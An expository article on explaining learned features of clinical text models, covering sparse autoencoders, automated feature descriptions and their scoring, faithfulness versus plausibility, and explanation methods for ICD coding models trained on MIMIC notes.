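# Explaining the learned features of clinical text models with natural-language passages

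## What a learned feature is and what an explanation of it must show

A clinical text model is a neural network that uses clinical notes or other medical text to predict, retrieve or write something. A hospital might use one to assign billing codes to a patient's record, or to estimate the chance that the patient will return within a month. The network turns the text into long lists of numbers, and its output depends on patterns in those numbers, which researchers call features. Features come without labels, so several recent methods use a language model to supply an explanatory passage, which describes what a feature responds to or what a prediction depends on. The passage is either selected from existing documents or newly written.

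Such a passage may describe the feature incorrectly, or describe it correctly when the feature has no effect on the prediction. Even if the description is correct and the feature does affect the prediction, the passage may show that the model predicts on grounds no doctor should accept.

Much of the research uses MIMIC, a family of de-identified record datasets from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the current collection of notes, which holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports. To protect privacy, its makers replaced every name, date or other identifier they detected with three underscores. Models trained on MIMIC therefore learn from one hospital's writing habits, and from notes full of blanks that doctors would not normally type.

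### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a discharge summary, which staff write when a patient leaves hospital, includes the sentence "Mr. ___ became short of breath overnight and improved after IV furosemide." Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid. Doctors often give it through a vein (IV) when heart failure has caused fluid to build up in the lungs. A model uses the summary to estimate the chance of readmission within 30 days.

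Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "furosemide" might become "fur", "ose" and "mide". The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then recalculates every vector using the others, so the vector at "mide" comes to contain information about the breathlessness mentioned earlier in the sentence. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, each token has 512 of them at every layer.

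At the end, the model condenses the note into a single vector **h**, multiplies each number in **h** by a learned weight, and adds up the results. A standard formula, the logistic function, converts the sum into a probability, so a sum of 1.4 becomes 0.80. Anyone can print out every number in this calculation, but none of them has an evident meaning.

### Why single neurons mix several meanings

A single neuron, which is one position in the vector, may not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

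One likely cause is superposition. A network can represent far more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few patterns occur at once.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a calculation. In their example, four equally common patterns, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next word correctly after A, but otherwise has three equally likely words to choose from, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.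 Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires for two patterns.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, the technical name for an SAE feature. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder adds the directions back together:

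$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here **x** is the original activation, **f** the list of latent strengths and **x̂** the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of the decoder matrix are the directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

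The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent strengths, which penalizes every latent the autoencoder uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for fluid overload, (−0.5, 0.87) for diuretic drugs and (−0.5, −0.87) for de-identification blanks. The encoder uses the same three directions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and all biases are zero. For the activation (1.9, 0.2), the encoder computes 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12, and ReLU leaves 1.9, 0 and 0, so only the fluid overload latent is active. The decoder returns (1.9, 0), which differs from the original by 0.2 in the second number, so the squared error is 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is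 0.19 and the total loss is 0.23. The first neuron alone would be hard to interpret, because it rises with fluid overload and falls with either of the other patterns.

The toy example also shows why sparsity matters. If fluid overload at strength 2 and a diuretic at strength 1 coincide, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 1.5, 0 and 0, so it misses the diuretic, and the squared error rises to about 0.75. Real activation spaces have far more room, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the same interference limits them. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and focused on a dictionary that split 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

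Later designs change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity, partly because the penalty above shrinks the strengths of latents as well as reducing how many are active. The TopK version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises only the number of latents that exceed their thresholds. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains nested dictionaries of growing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

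The nested design addresses a fault that affects explanations. In a large dictionary, a narrow latent can take over some of the inputs that a broad latent would otherwise respond to. Bussmann and colleagues describe a latent for female words that stopped responding to "Lily" once another latent covered that name. The description "female names" would fit most examples but be wrong about "Lily", which readers would not think to check.

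A more basic doubt is whether the latents correspond to anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones, while TopK recovered 43%. This is a concern for medicine because a rare diagnosis is the kind of pattern such a dictionary would miss.

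They then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. The researchers still trained the remaining weights in each restricted version, and in the one that matched full training on interpretability, every direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. Even so, being easy to describe is weak evidence that a latent is a unit in the model's own computation. Stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a feature to see how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responded to apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect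 if the model used that latent to write possessives and contractions.

### Why highlighted words were not enough

An older and still common way to explain a text model is to highlight the words that mattered most to its prediction. But a highlight on "furosemide" would look the same whether the model was responding to heart failure, diuretics, any drug name, or the phrase "improved after", which tends to come near the end of a hospital stay.

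Image researchers encountered this limit early. *CRAFT* (2022) describes heatmaps as showing which parts of an image influence a model's output, but not what the model detects there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird classification usually mark the head or upper body regardless of species, so a reader cannot tell whether colour, texture or shape determined the classification.

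Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) show in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* that clinical notes create further problems. They fine-tuned a domain-adapted version of ModernBERT, a neural network for text, on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the group's median. They explained its predictions with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes random sets of words from a note, records the model's probability for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula whose weights serve as importance scores for the words.

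The researchers removed LIME's ten top-ranked tokens one at a time from 20 test notes. The first one or two removals usually cut the model's confidence sharply, but removals after the third or fourth changed it little, so a reader who studies all ten tokens would mostly be looking at noise. LIME's highest-ranked tokens included "no", "and", "Your", assorted numbers and underscores. After the researchers filtered out such tokens, the list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

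For their last demonstration, they wrote a short, coherent note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to produce 500 damaged copies. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One scored 0.778 although it ended "Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." LIME builds its explanation from the model's predictions on text like this, which resembles nothing in the training data. The study is small, with one model and one diagnosis. It also gives no score for the intact note, so readers can't tell how much the damage changed the prediction.

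In MIMIC, each run of underscores marks a deleted identifier, and a long or complicated stay could well produce more names and dates to delete. The model may therefore have learned to use the underscores, which Miok and colleagues treat as uninformative formatting. If so, the highlight was correct despite looking odd, and the filtered list, which urologists would prefer, left out part of what the model used.

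Researchers also long displayed attention weights as explanations. Many text networks compute these weights, one for each token, when they combine the tokens' vectors. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often shuffle the weights, or replace them with very different ones, and leave the prediction almost unchanged. Positive diabetes cases, from one of their two tasks that used MIMIC discharge summaries, were an exception. The predictions in these cases depended on a few telling words, and moving the weights did change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the substitute weights did not come from any trained model, and that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed that anyone who wants to know how important a word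 is should use methods designed to measure that. Better measurements of importance would still not show what the model had detected in the word.

### What kind of passage, and of what

Explanatory passages are meant to supply that missing content, and how far a reader can trust them depends partly on whether the text is selected or generated. Some methods select existing text, such as a sentence from the patient's own note or from another patient's record. A person wrote that sentence about a patient, but it may match the feature poorly. Other methods have a language model write new text, which can state a general pattern that no single note spells out but can also be wrong about the record.

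A passage may describe a feature across all notes ("responds to drugs that remove excess fluid") or account for one prediction ("this patient's risk is high because he needed furosemide"). These claims need separate evidence, because the description of the fluid latent could be perfect even if the latent contributed nothing to this patient's score. Descriptions are usually checked with a detection score, which measures how well a judge can use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature, not whether the feature affected a prediction.

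It also matters whether the passage is produced before or after the prediction. Most passages are produced afterward, by a separate procedure that explains the result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that the text accurately describes the model. The alternative is to produce the passage first and have the model predict from it. If the model receives nothing else, its prediction cannot depend on information missing from the passage, but it can still depend on unexpected properties of the passage, such as its length or tone. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing.

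### Faithfulness, plausibility and justification

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model is right. Justification means medically sound grounds for a decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, because the correct argument exists independently of any model.

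Suppose the model puts the invented patient's chance of readmission at 0.80, and researchers ablate three latents, one at a time. Ablating the latent for fluid overload leaves the probability at 0.80. Ablating one that responds to mentions of a cardiology consultation lowers it to 0.50, and ablating one that responds to de-identification blanks lowers it to 0.65. There are now three candidate passages to explain the prediction.

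| Passage | Faithful? | Plausible? | Sound medical grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He needed an intravenous diuretic for fluid in the lungs." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A cardiologist saw him during the stay." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The note contains many blanks where names once stood." | Yes | No | No |

The diuretic passage is medically sound and would support an early follow-up visit, but the model did not use that information. The cardiology passage is the most troublesome. It describes the model accurately, and a doctor would probably accept it because cardiologists tend to see sicker patients. But a consultation records a staff decision and is only weak evidence about the patient's heart. In a hospital that sends everyone over 70 to a cardiologist, the same model would flag healthy patients as well as sick ones.

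When a passage uses a latent to explain a prediction, faithfulness requires an accurate description of the latent and, separately, proof that it affected the output. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the evidence that researchers extract from a model, such as attention weights, from the interpretation that people place on it. The evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it, and the interpretation can be wrong. For a latent, the evidence is its pattern of activation and the interpretation is the description.

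Each property needs its own kind of test. User studies can measure plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, for example by erasing what the explanation names and recording the change. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a large network loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Justification depends on medical evidence from outside the model. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an article written for clinicians, therefore treats autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact. Active latents for lung oedema and an enlarged heart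 may raise suspicion of heart failure but do not confirm it.

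## Describing a feature from the text that activates it

Most feature descriptions come from the same procedure. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly a feature responds to each token. They collect excerpts in which the feature was active, mark the tokens it responded to, and ask a language model, the explainer, what the excerpts have in common. The answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, becomes the description. A second language model, the judge, then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

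For the fluid overload latent in the earlier example, the excerpts might include "crackles at both lung bases" and "diuresed 3 litres overnight", and the explainer might produce the description "signs or treatment of excess fluid in the body". The description is good if the judge can use it to sort new excerpts correctly.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers applied the procedure to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. Their judge estimated the activation at every token, and each description's score was the correlation between the estimates and the real values. According to Feldhus and Kopf's *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. Many neurons respond to several meanings, so later researchers mostly describe SAE latents instead.

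The choice of text limits what the explainer can find. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B language model, using autoencoders with 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's latents never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. A latent for a rare disease could easily be among them. Or it might activate in web text only for an everyday concept related to its clinical meaning, which is a reason to relabel features using clinical notes.

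### Summarize and Score

In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions by having a language model write new text from them. Their method, Summarize and Score, works for any function that turns a piece of text into one number, such as a latent's activation averaged over the tokens.

The method starts from phrases. It feeds the three-word phrases in a corpus through *f*, keeps the 50 that produce the strongest response, and passes a random 30 of them to GPT-3, which proposes five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten short texts that fit the description and ten that do not. The score compares the average response to the two sets:

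$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the function's response over the corpus. Suppose σ_f is 0.4 and the fluid latent averages 1.3 on texts written from "signs of excess fluid" and 0.1 on unrelated texts, which gives a score of 3. If the latent averages only 0.9 on texts written from another candidate, "swollen legs", that candidate scores 2, and the method returns "signs of excess fluid".

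To check whether the answers were right, Singh and colleagues built 54 functions with known meanings from keyphrases such as "sports news" and "sarcasm". Each function used an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and returned a higher number the closer a text was to the keyphrase. Summarize and Score recovered 88% of the keyphrases, compared with 75% for the same summaries without the scoring step. Accuracy fell to 67% when the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset, and to 68% when the researchers added heavy noise to the responses. Some wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but others were useless, such as "language" for "ungrammatical". Real features are probably harder to explain, since each of these functions had a single meaning with a short name.

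The researchers then tested the method on BERT, an older text network, using a dictionary of 1,500 directions that others had learned from its activations. They compared 31 descriptions written by people with the method's descriptions, which scored higher 61% of the time, with a mean of 1.6 against 1.0. This comparison favours the method because the method uses the same score to choose among candidate descriptions. Scores tended to be lower in BERT's deeper layers.

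The score penalises descriptions that are too broad, but it cannot detect ones that are too narrow. A person had labelled one direction as the verb "left", in the sense of leaving, and that label scored 4.44. The method's description, "leaving or being left", scored 0.90, presumably because a text about leaving need not contain the word "left". But if a latent responds to all diuretics, the description "furosemide" would score very well, because every text written from it would mention a diuretic.

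Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the BERT directions and read the descriptions of the 25 directions with the largest weights. They found that 96% of the descriptions were relevant to the task when the classifier sorted news by topic, but only 35% were when it recognised emotions in tweets. Reading the other descriptions can't show whether they were wrong or correctly described irrelevant patterns that the classifier had learned to use.

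### Detection and embedding scores

To compute the detection score, Paulo and colleagues show the judge the description and five shuffled excerpts at a time, and the judge marks each one 1 or 0. In their main tests each latent had 100 activating excerpts, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 random non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers. The median was 0.74, and half of the latents fell between 0.63 and 0.85. Random descriptions scored 0.51. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 of the latents also had a median of 0.74, so a better explainer might not have helped much. (Researchers working on medical codes have used an outlier test instead, in which the task is to find the excerpt that does not belong.)

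The embedding score replaces the judge with a small embedding model. The description serves as a search query, and the model ranks the excerpts by their similarity to it. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one. The median score was 0.68. The researchers estimate that this method costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, compared with $588 for detection with an open-weight judge.

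This saving makes the score less reliable for some latents, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. One latent responded to words such as "plus" when they join two things. Its description, which mentioned logical operators and conjunctions, let a judge predict the activations token by token with a correlation of 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, worse than chance, since sentences with "plus" can be about potato bread or comic books. A latent for "no evidence of" in clinical notes would probably have the same problem.

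A third score, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each excerpt and asks the judge whether the marked tokens fit the description. It agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. But the number of marks can reveal which excerpts activate the feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for GPT-2 latents stored on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the non-activating excerpts, and only counted marks, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating excerpts accepted and the share of non-activating excerpts rejected.)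 Detection excerpts have no marks, so this rule can't be used on them. Chen recommends that researchers publish, beside each score, the best result a rule can achieve without the description.

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random sample of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together these choices changed scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested, but mainly when averaged across latents. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the ten latents that scored best on one random sample were about as likely as any others to be in the top ten on the next. A hospital that relies on a handful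 of latents therefore needs scores for those specific latents from several samples.

### What the strongest excerpts leave out

Many pipelines show the explainer only the excerpts with the highest activations, which tend to be the clearest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. An explainer given only the top excerpts would miss this range.

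Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a latent's top-activating excerpts with descriptions based on excerpts from its full range of activations. For one latent, the top excerpts led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the full range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the latent responded partly to spelling. The detection score was 0.74 for the first description and 0.93 for the second.

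Wider sampling can also make the pattern harder to identify. For another latent, the top excerpts gave a clear description about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. Excerpts from the full range gave a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Across all the latents, the median score was 0.74 with excerpts from the full range and 0.72 with top excerpts only. Although the medians were close, descriptions from top excerpts produced fewer false positives but missed more of the weak activations.

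*Scaling Monosemanticity* treats weak activations as less of a concern because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This may be less reassuring for a risk model. If a latent for fluid in the lungs is also weakly active on any mention of breathlessness, it could slightly raise the scores of many patients with asthma, and the description would not show this.

### Why a balanced test flatters a description

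Suppose a judge accepts 90% of activating excerpts and 10% of non-activating ones. In a test with 100 of each, the judge accepts 90 activating excerpts and 10 non-activating ones, so precision, the share of accepted excerpts that activate the feature, is 90%.

Now suppose the feature fires on 1% of excerpts in ordinary notes. Out of 10,000 excerpts, 100 activate it, and the judge accepts 90 of those. The judge also accepts 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990. Precision is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%, although neither the judge nor the description has changed. In general, if the feature fires on a share π of excerpts, and the judge accepts a share r of activating and q of non-activating ones,

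$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their text. At an activation rate of 0.1%, precision in this example drops below 1%.

Whether anyone notices depends on the score.

| Score | Balanced test | Feature fires on 1% of excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, or AUROC from yes/no answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
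| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Purity | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not change, because they depend only on how the judge scores each group. The usual detection and embedding scores would therefore not show the problem. Precision and F1 show it, but only if the test excerpts occur in their natural proportions. Purity, one of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, also shows it. Purity ranks natural excerpts by activation and uses average precision to measure how highly those that fit the description rank. The purity values in the table assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to activation strength. However, purity also varied greatly between random samples.

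Small tests make this worse. To reach 90% precision on a feature that fires on 1% of excerpts, the judge could wrongly accept only about one non-activating excerpt in 1,000. A test with 100 such excerpts cannot confirm an error rate that low. Even if the judge made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would put precision below 25%.

The detection score also depends on the source of the non-activating excerpts. The description "notes about a hospital patient" could score highly for almost any clinical latent if those excerpts are random web pages, but it would be worthless if they are other discharge summaries.

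### Trying to prove a description wrong

Random excerpts rarely fall near the boundary between text that activates the feature and text that doesn't. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for non-activating sentences that closely resemble activating ones. For the fluid latent, a useful such sentence would be "takes furosemide for high blood pressure, no swelling". They say existing methods produce overly broad descriptions, and propose an explainer that builds a description from separate components and refines it over several rounds.

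A description can also be accurate without singling out its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The collection comes from research on grammatical agreement, so other dictionaries may have less overlap. A detection score cannot reveal overlap because it involves only one feature. McCann proposes a discrimination score, for which the judge compares two texts: one that activates the feature but not a similar neighbour, and one that activates the neighbour but not the feature. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also treats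 contrast with neighbouring features as part of the evidence that a description needs.

The harshest test so far examined features that researchers had associated with reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 latents that best separated worked solutions from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They first inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, counting even small effects.

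A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then tried to refute the label for 248 of the remaining latents. It proposed what each latent might respond to instead of reasoning, and wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half of the highest value seen on real reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each latent, and it refuted the label for all 248. Many of the latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic framing.

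The test is deliberately strict, and a counterexample that takes ten rounds to find may hardly ever occur in practice. The result also refutes only one label for the latent, and another, such as "phrases that open a plan", might have passed. The same experiment would be easy to run on a clinical model. If inserting "furosemide" into a note about a skin rash activates a latent labelled "heart failure", the label should name the drug.

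### What triggers a feature and what the feature changes

All of these tests concern the input side, the text that activates a feature. A feature also has an output side, its effect on the rest of the computation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, locate the input side in a latent's encoder direction and the output side in its decoder direction. Comparing the encoder direction with the model's input token vectors shows which tokens tend to activate the latent. Comparing the decoder direction with the weights that produce the output shows which tokens the latent makes more likely.

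In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the latents with a clear link to input tokens were mostly in the early layers, and those with a clear link to output tokens were mostly in the late ones. To check the output links, Liu and Deng ablated latents in Llama and in Gemma 2 9B and recorded the change in the score of the token that each latent should promote. They paired each of these latents with a comparable one that had no clear link, and the linked latent produced the larger change in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. But only about a quarter of Gemma's latents had a clear link to output tokens, so this method leaves most of them undescribed.

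Paulo and colleagues found a latent that was hard to describe from its inputs, with a detection score of 0.6, but raising its activation made the model produce words about reputation. For such cases they propose an intervention score. They amplify the latent while the model writes, and measure how much more likely the judge finds the description after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor input-based score does not mean that a latent has no describable role.

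In the readmission model, a latent can be strongly active without affecting the prediction. Suppose the autoencoder works on the final vector **h**, which the model multiplies by its weights **w**. Ablating a latent of strength z with decoder direction **d** lowers the sum by z(**w**·**d**). If the cardiology latent has strength 2 and **w**·**d** is 0.7, the sum falls from 1.4 to 0 and the probability from 0.80 to 0.50. If **w**·**d** is 0 for the fluid overload latent, ablating it changes nothing, however strongly it was active. For an autoencoder on an earlier layer, this calculation doesn't work, and researchers have to rerun the rest of the model without the latent.

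In a language model, an output-side description can list the words that a latent promotes. A readmission model has only one output, so the description can only give the latent's effect on the predicted risk.

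## Describing the features of a medical coding model

A medical coding model has thousands of outputs, whereas the readmission model in the earlier examples has one. Each output corresponds to a code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of diagnoses and procedures. In the tenth revision, ICD-10, the code I10 means ordinary high blood pressure and I48.91 means unspecified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Hospitals use the codes for billing, audits and public reporting. Trained staff usually assign them by hand, which is slow and prone to error. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) count 7,942 different ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, and the 150 discharge summaries they studied had about 16 codes each.

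Each code has an official definition, so researchers can compare what a feature responds to with the diagnoses it affects. Coding also has a clear standard of justification, because auditors want to see the passage in the note that supports the code.

### Label attention

The usual way to explain a coding model is label attention, which gives every token a separate weight for every code. In CAML, an early model of this kind, the calculation for code *l* is

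$$a_{j,l} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\mathbf{u}_l^\top \mathbf{t}_j), \qquad \mathbf{h}_l = \sum_j a_{j,l}\,\mathbf{t}_j, \qquad p_l = \sigma(\mathbf{z}_l^\top \mathbf{h}_l)$$

Here **t**ⱼ is the vector for token *j*, and **u**ₗ is a vector the model learns for the code. Their product is the token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 2 get weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The model then averages the token vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a second learned vector **z**ₗ, and converts the product into a probability with the logistic function σ. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the model assigns the code. A later model, LAAT, adds a layer before the scoring step. PLM-ICD combines LAAT's attention with a network already trained on biomedical and clinical text.

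To explain why a model assigned a code, researchers highlight the tokens with the largest weights. Li and colleagues tested whether these highlights were faithful by editing the notes. When they kept only the 200 most heavily weighted tokens, or 11–16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. The highlighted tokens therefore contained most of the information the model needed. Removing them reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than LAAT's, probably because PLM-ICD could use the same information elsewhere in the note.

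The highlights matched human judgement poorly. Medical professionals had marked the evidence for each code in the 150 summaries, and PLM-ICD's top 200 tokens matched the marked tokens with an F1 of 4.3%. The score is low partly because the annotators marked only about 13 tokens per code, so a list of 200 tokens that included all 13 would still score only about 12%. But the match was also poor in a test with 50 tokens, where the highest possible score is around 40% and PLM-ICD scored 8–10%.

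Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model, scored 30.1% when the researchers gave it a code and asked for the supporting text. Its selections are more plausible, but they come from a different model, so they don't explain why PLM-ICD chose the code. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, instead tried to improve the coding model's own highlights. They trained the model to withstand small input changes designed to mislead it and introduced a new highlighting method, AttInGrad. Together, these produced explanations about as good as those from a method trained on human annotations.

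Even a perfect highlight only identifies a token and can't show what information the token's vector contains from the surrounding words. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) gives an example in which label attention highlights the word "and" for code 998.59, a postoperative wound infection.

### How DILA links features to codes

In *DILA* (2024), the same three researchers put a sparse autoencoder inside the attention calculation. The name stands for dictionary label attention. The autoencoder rewrites each token's vector as a short list of active features, and a matrix **A**, with one row per feature and one column per code, turns those features into attention weights:

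$$a_{j,l} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\sum_i f_{j,i}\,A_{i,l}\Big)$$

Here *f*ⱼ,ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at token *j*. If a feature for wounds that fail to heal has strength 0.5 at "and", and its entry in the column for 998.59 is 4, the feature adds 2 to the token's score for that code, which explains why the token is highlighted. Most entries in the matrix are at or near zero, so a reader can use a code's column to list the few features that direct the model's attention to that code. Unlike a highlight, which applies to a single note, this list applies to every note.

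The matrix explains only where the model's attention goes. After the attention step, the model still averages the original dense vectors, which contain more than the features that drove the attention. The matrix also reveals some mistakes, such as the features Wu and colleagues found linked to the wrong codes.

The matrix is of little use until someone knows what its rows mean, and labelling thousands of features by hand would take too long. DILA labels them with a medical language model in two stages. It first gives the model five short contexts from clinical notes, four around tokens that strongly activate the feature and one outlier from elsewhere. If the model identifies the outlier, the feature passes, and the model then summarises in about eight words what the feature's contexts have in common.

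For the wound feature, the four contexts might mention dehiscence (the reopening of a wound), wound breakdown, an infected incision and delayed healing, while the fifth mentions a chest X-ray. The first stage matters because a language model will write a fluent summary of almost any four excerpts, even if they have nothing in common.

However, the model takes the outlier test before it writes the summary, so the test can only show that the contexts share a theme. The model could pass because all four contexts mention surgery, and then write "wound infection after surgery". Most later work tests the description itself with a detection score, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) does. DILA's summaries were never tested this way. Because the contexts come from the strongest activations, the summaries may also miss what the feature responds to more weakly, as Paulo and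 colleagues found with descriptions of web-text features.

### AutoCodeDL and the highlighted "and"

AutoCodeDL, the method in *Beyond Label Attention*, uses features to explain the tokens that a coding model highlights, without changing the model. Label attention first selects the important tokens for a code. An autoencoder then splits each token's vector into features, which AutoCodeDL looks up in a prebuilt dictionary. Each entry lists the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and the codes that depend on it most. Entries have no written description, so the reader has to infer the feature's meaning from the two lists.

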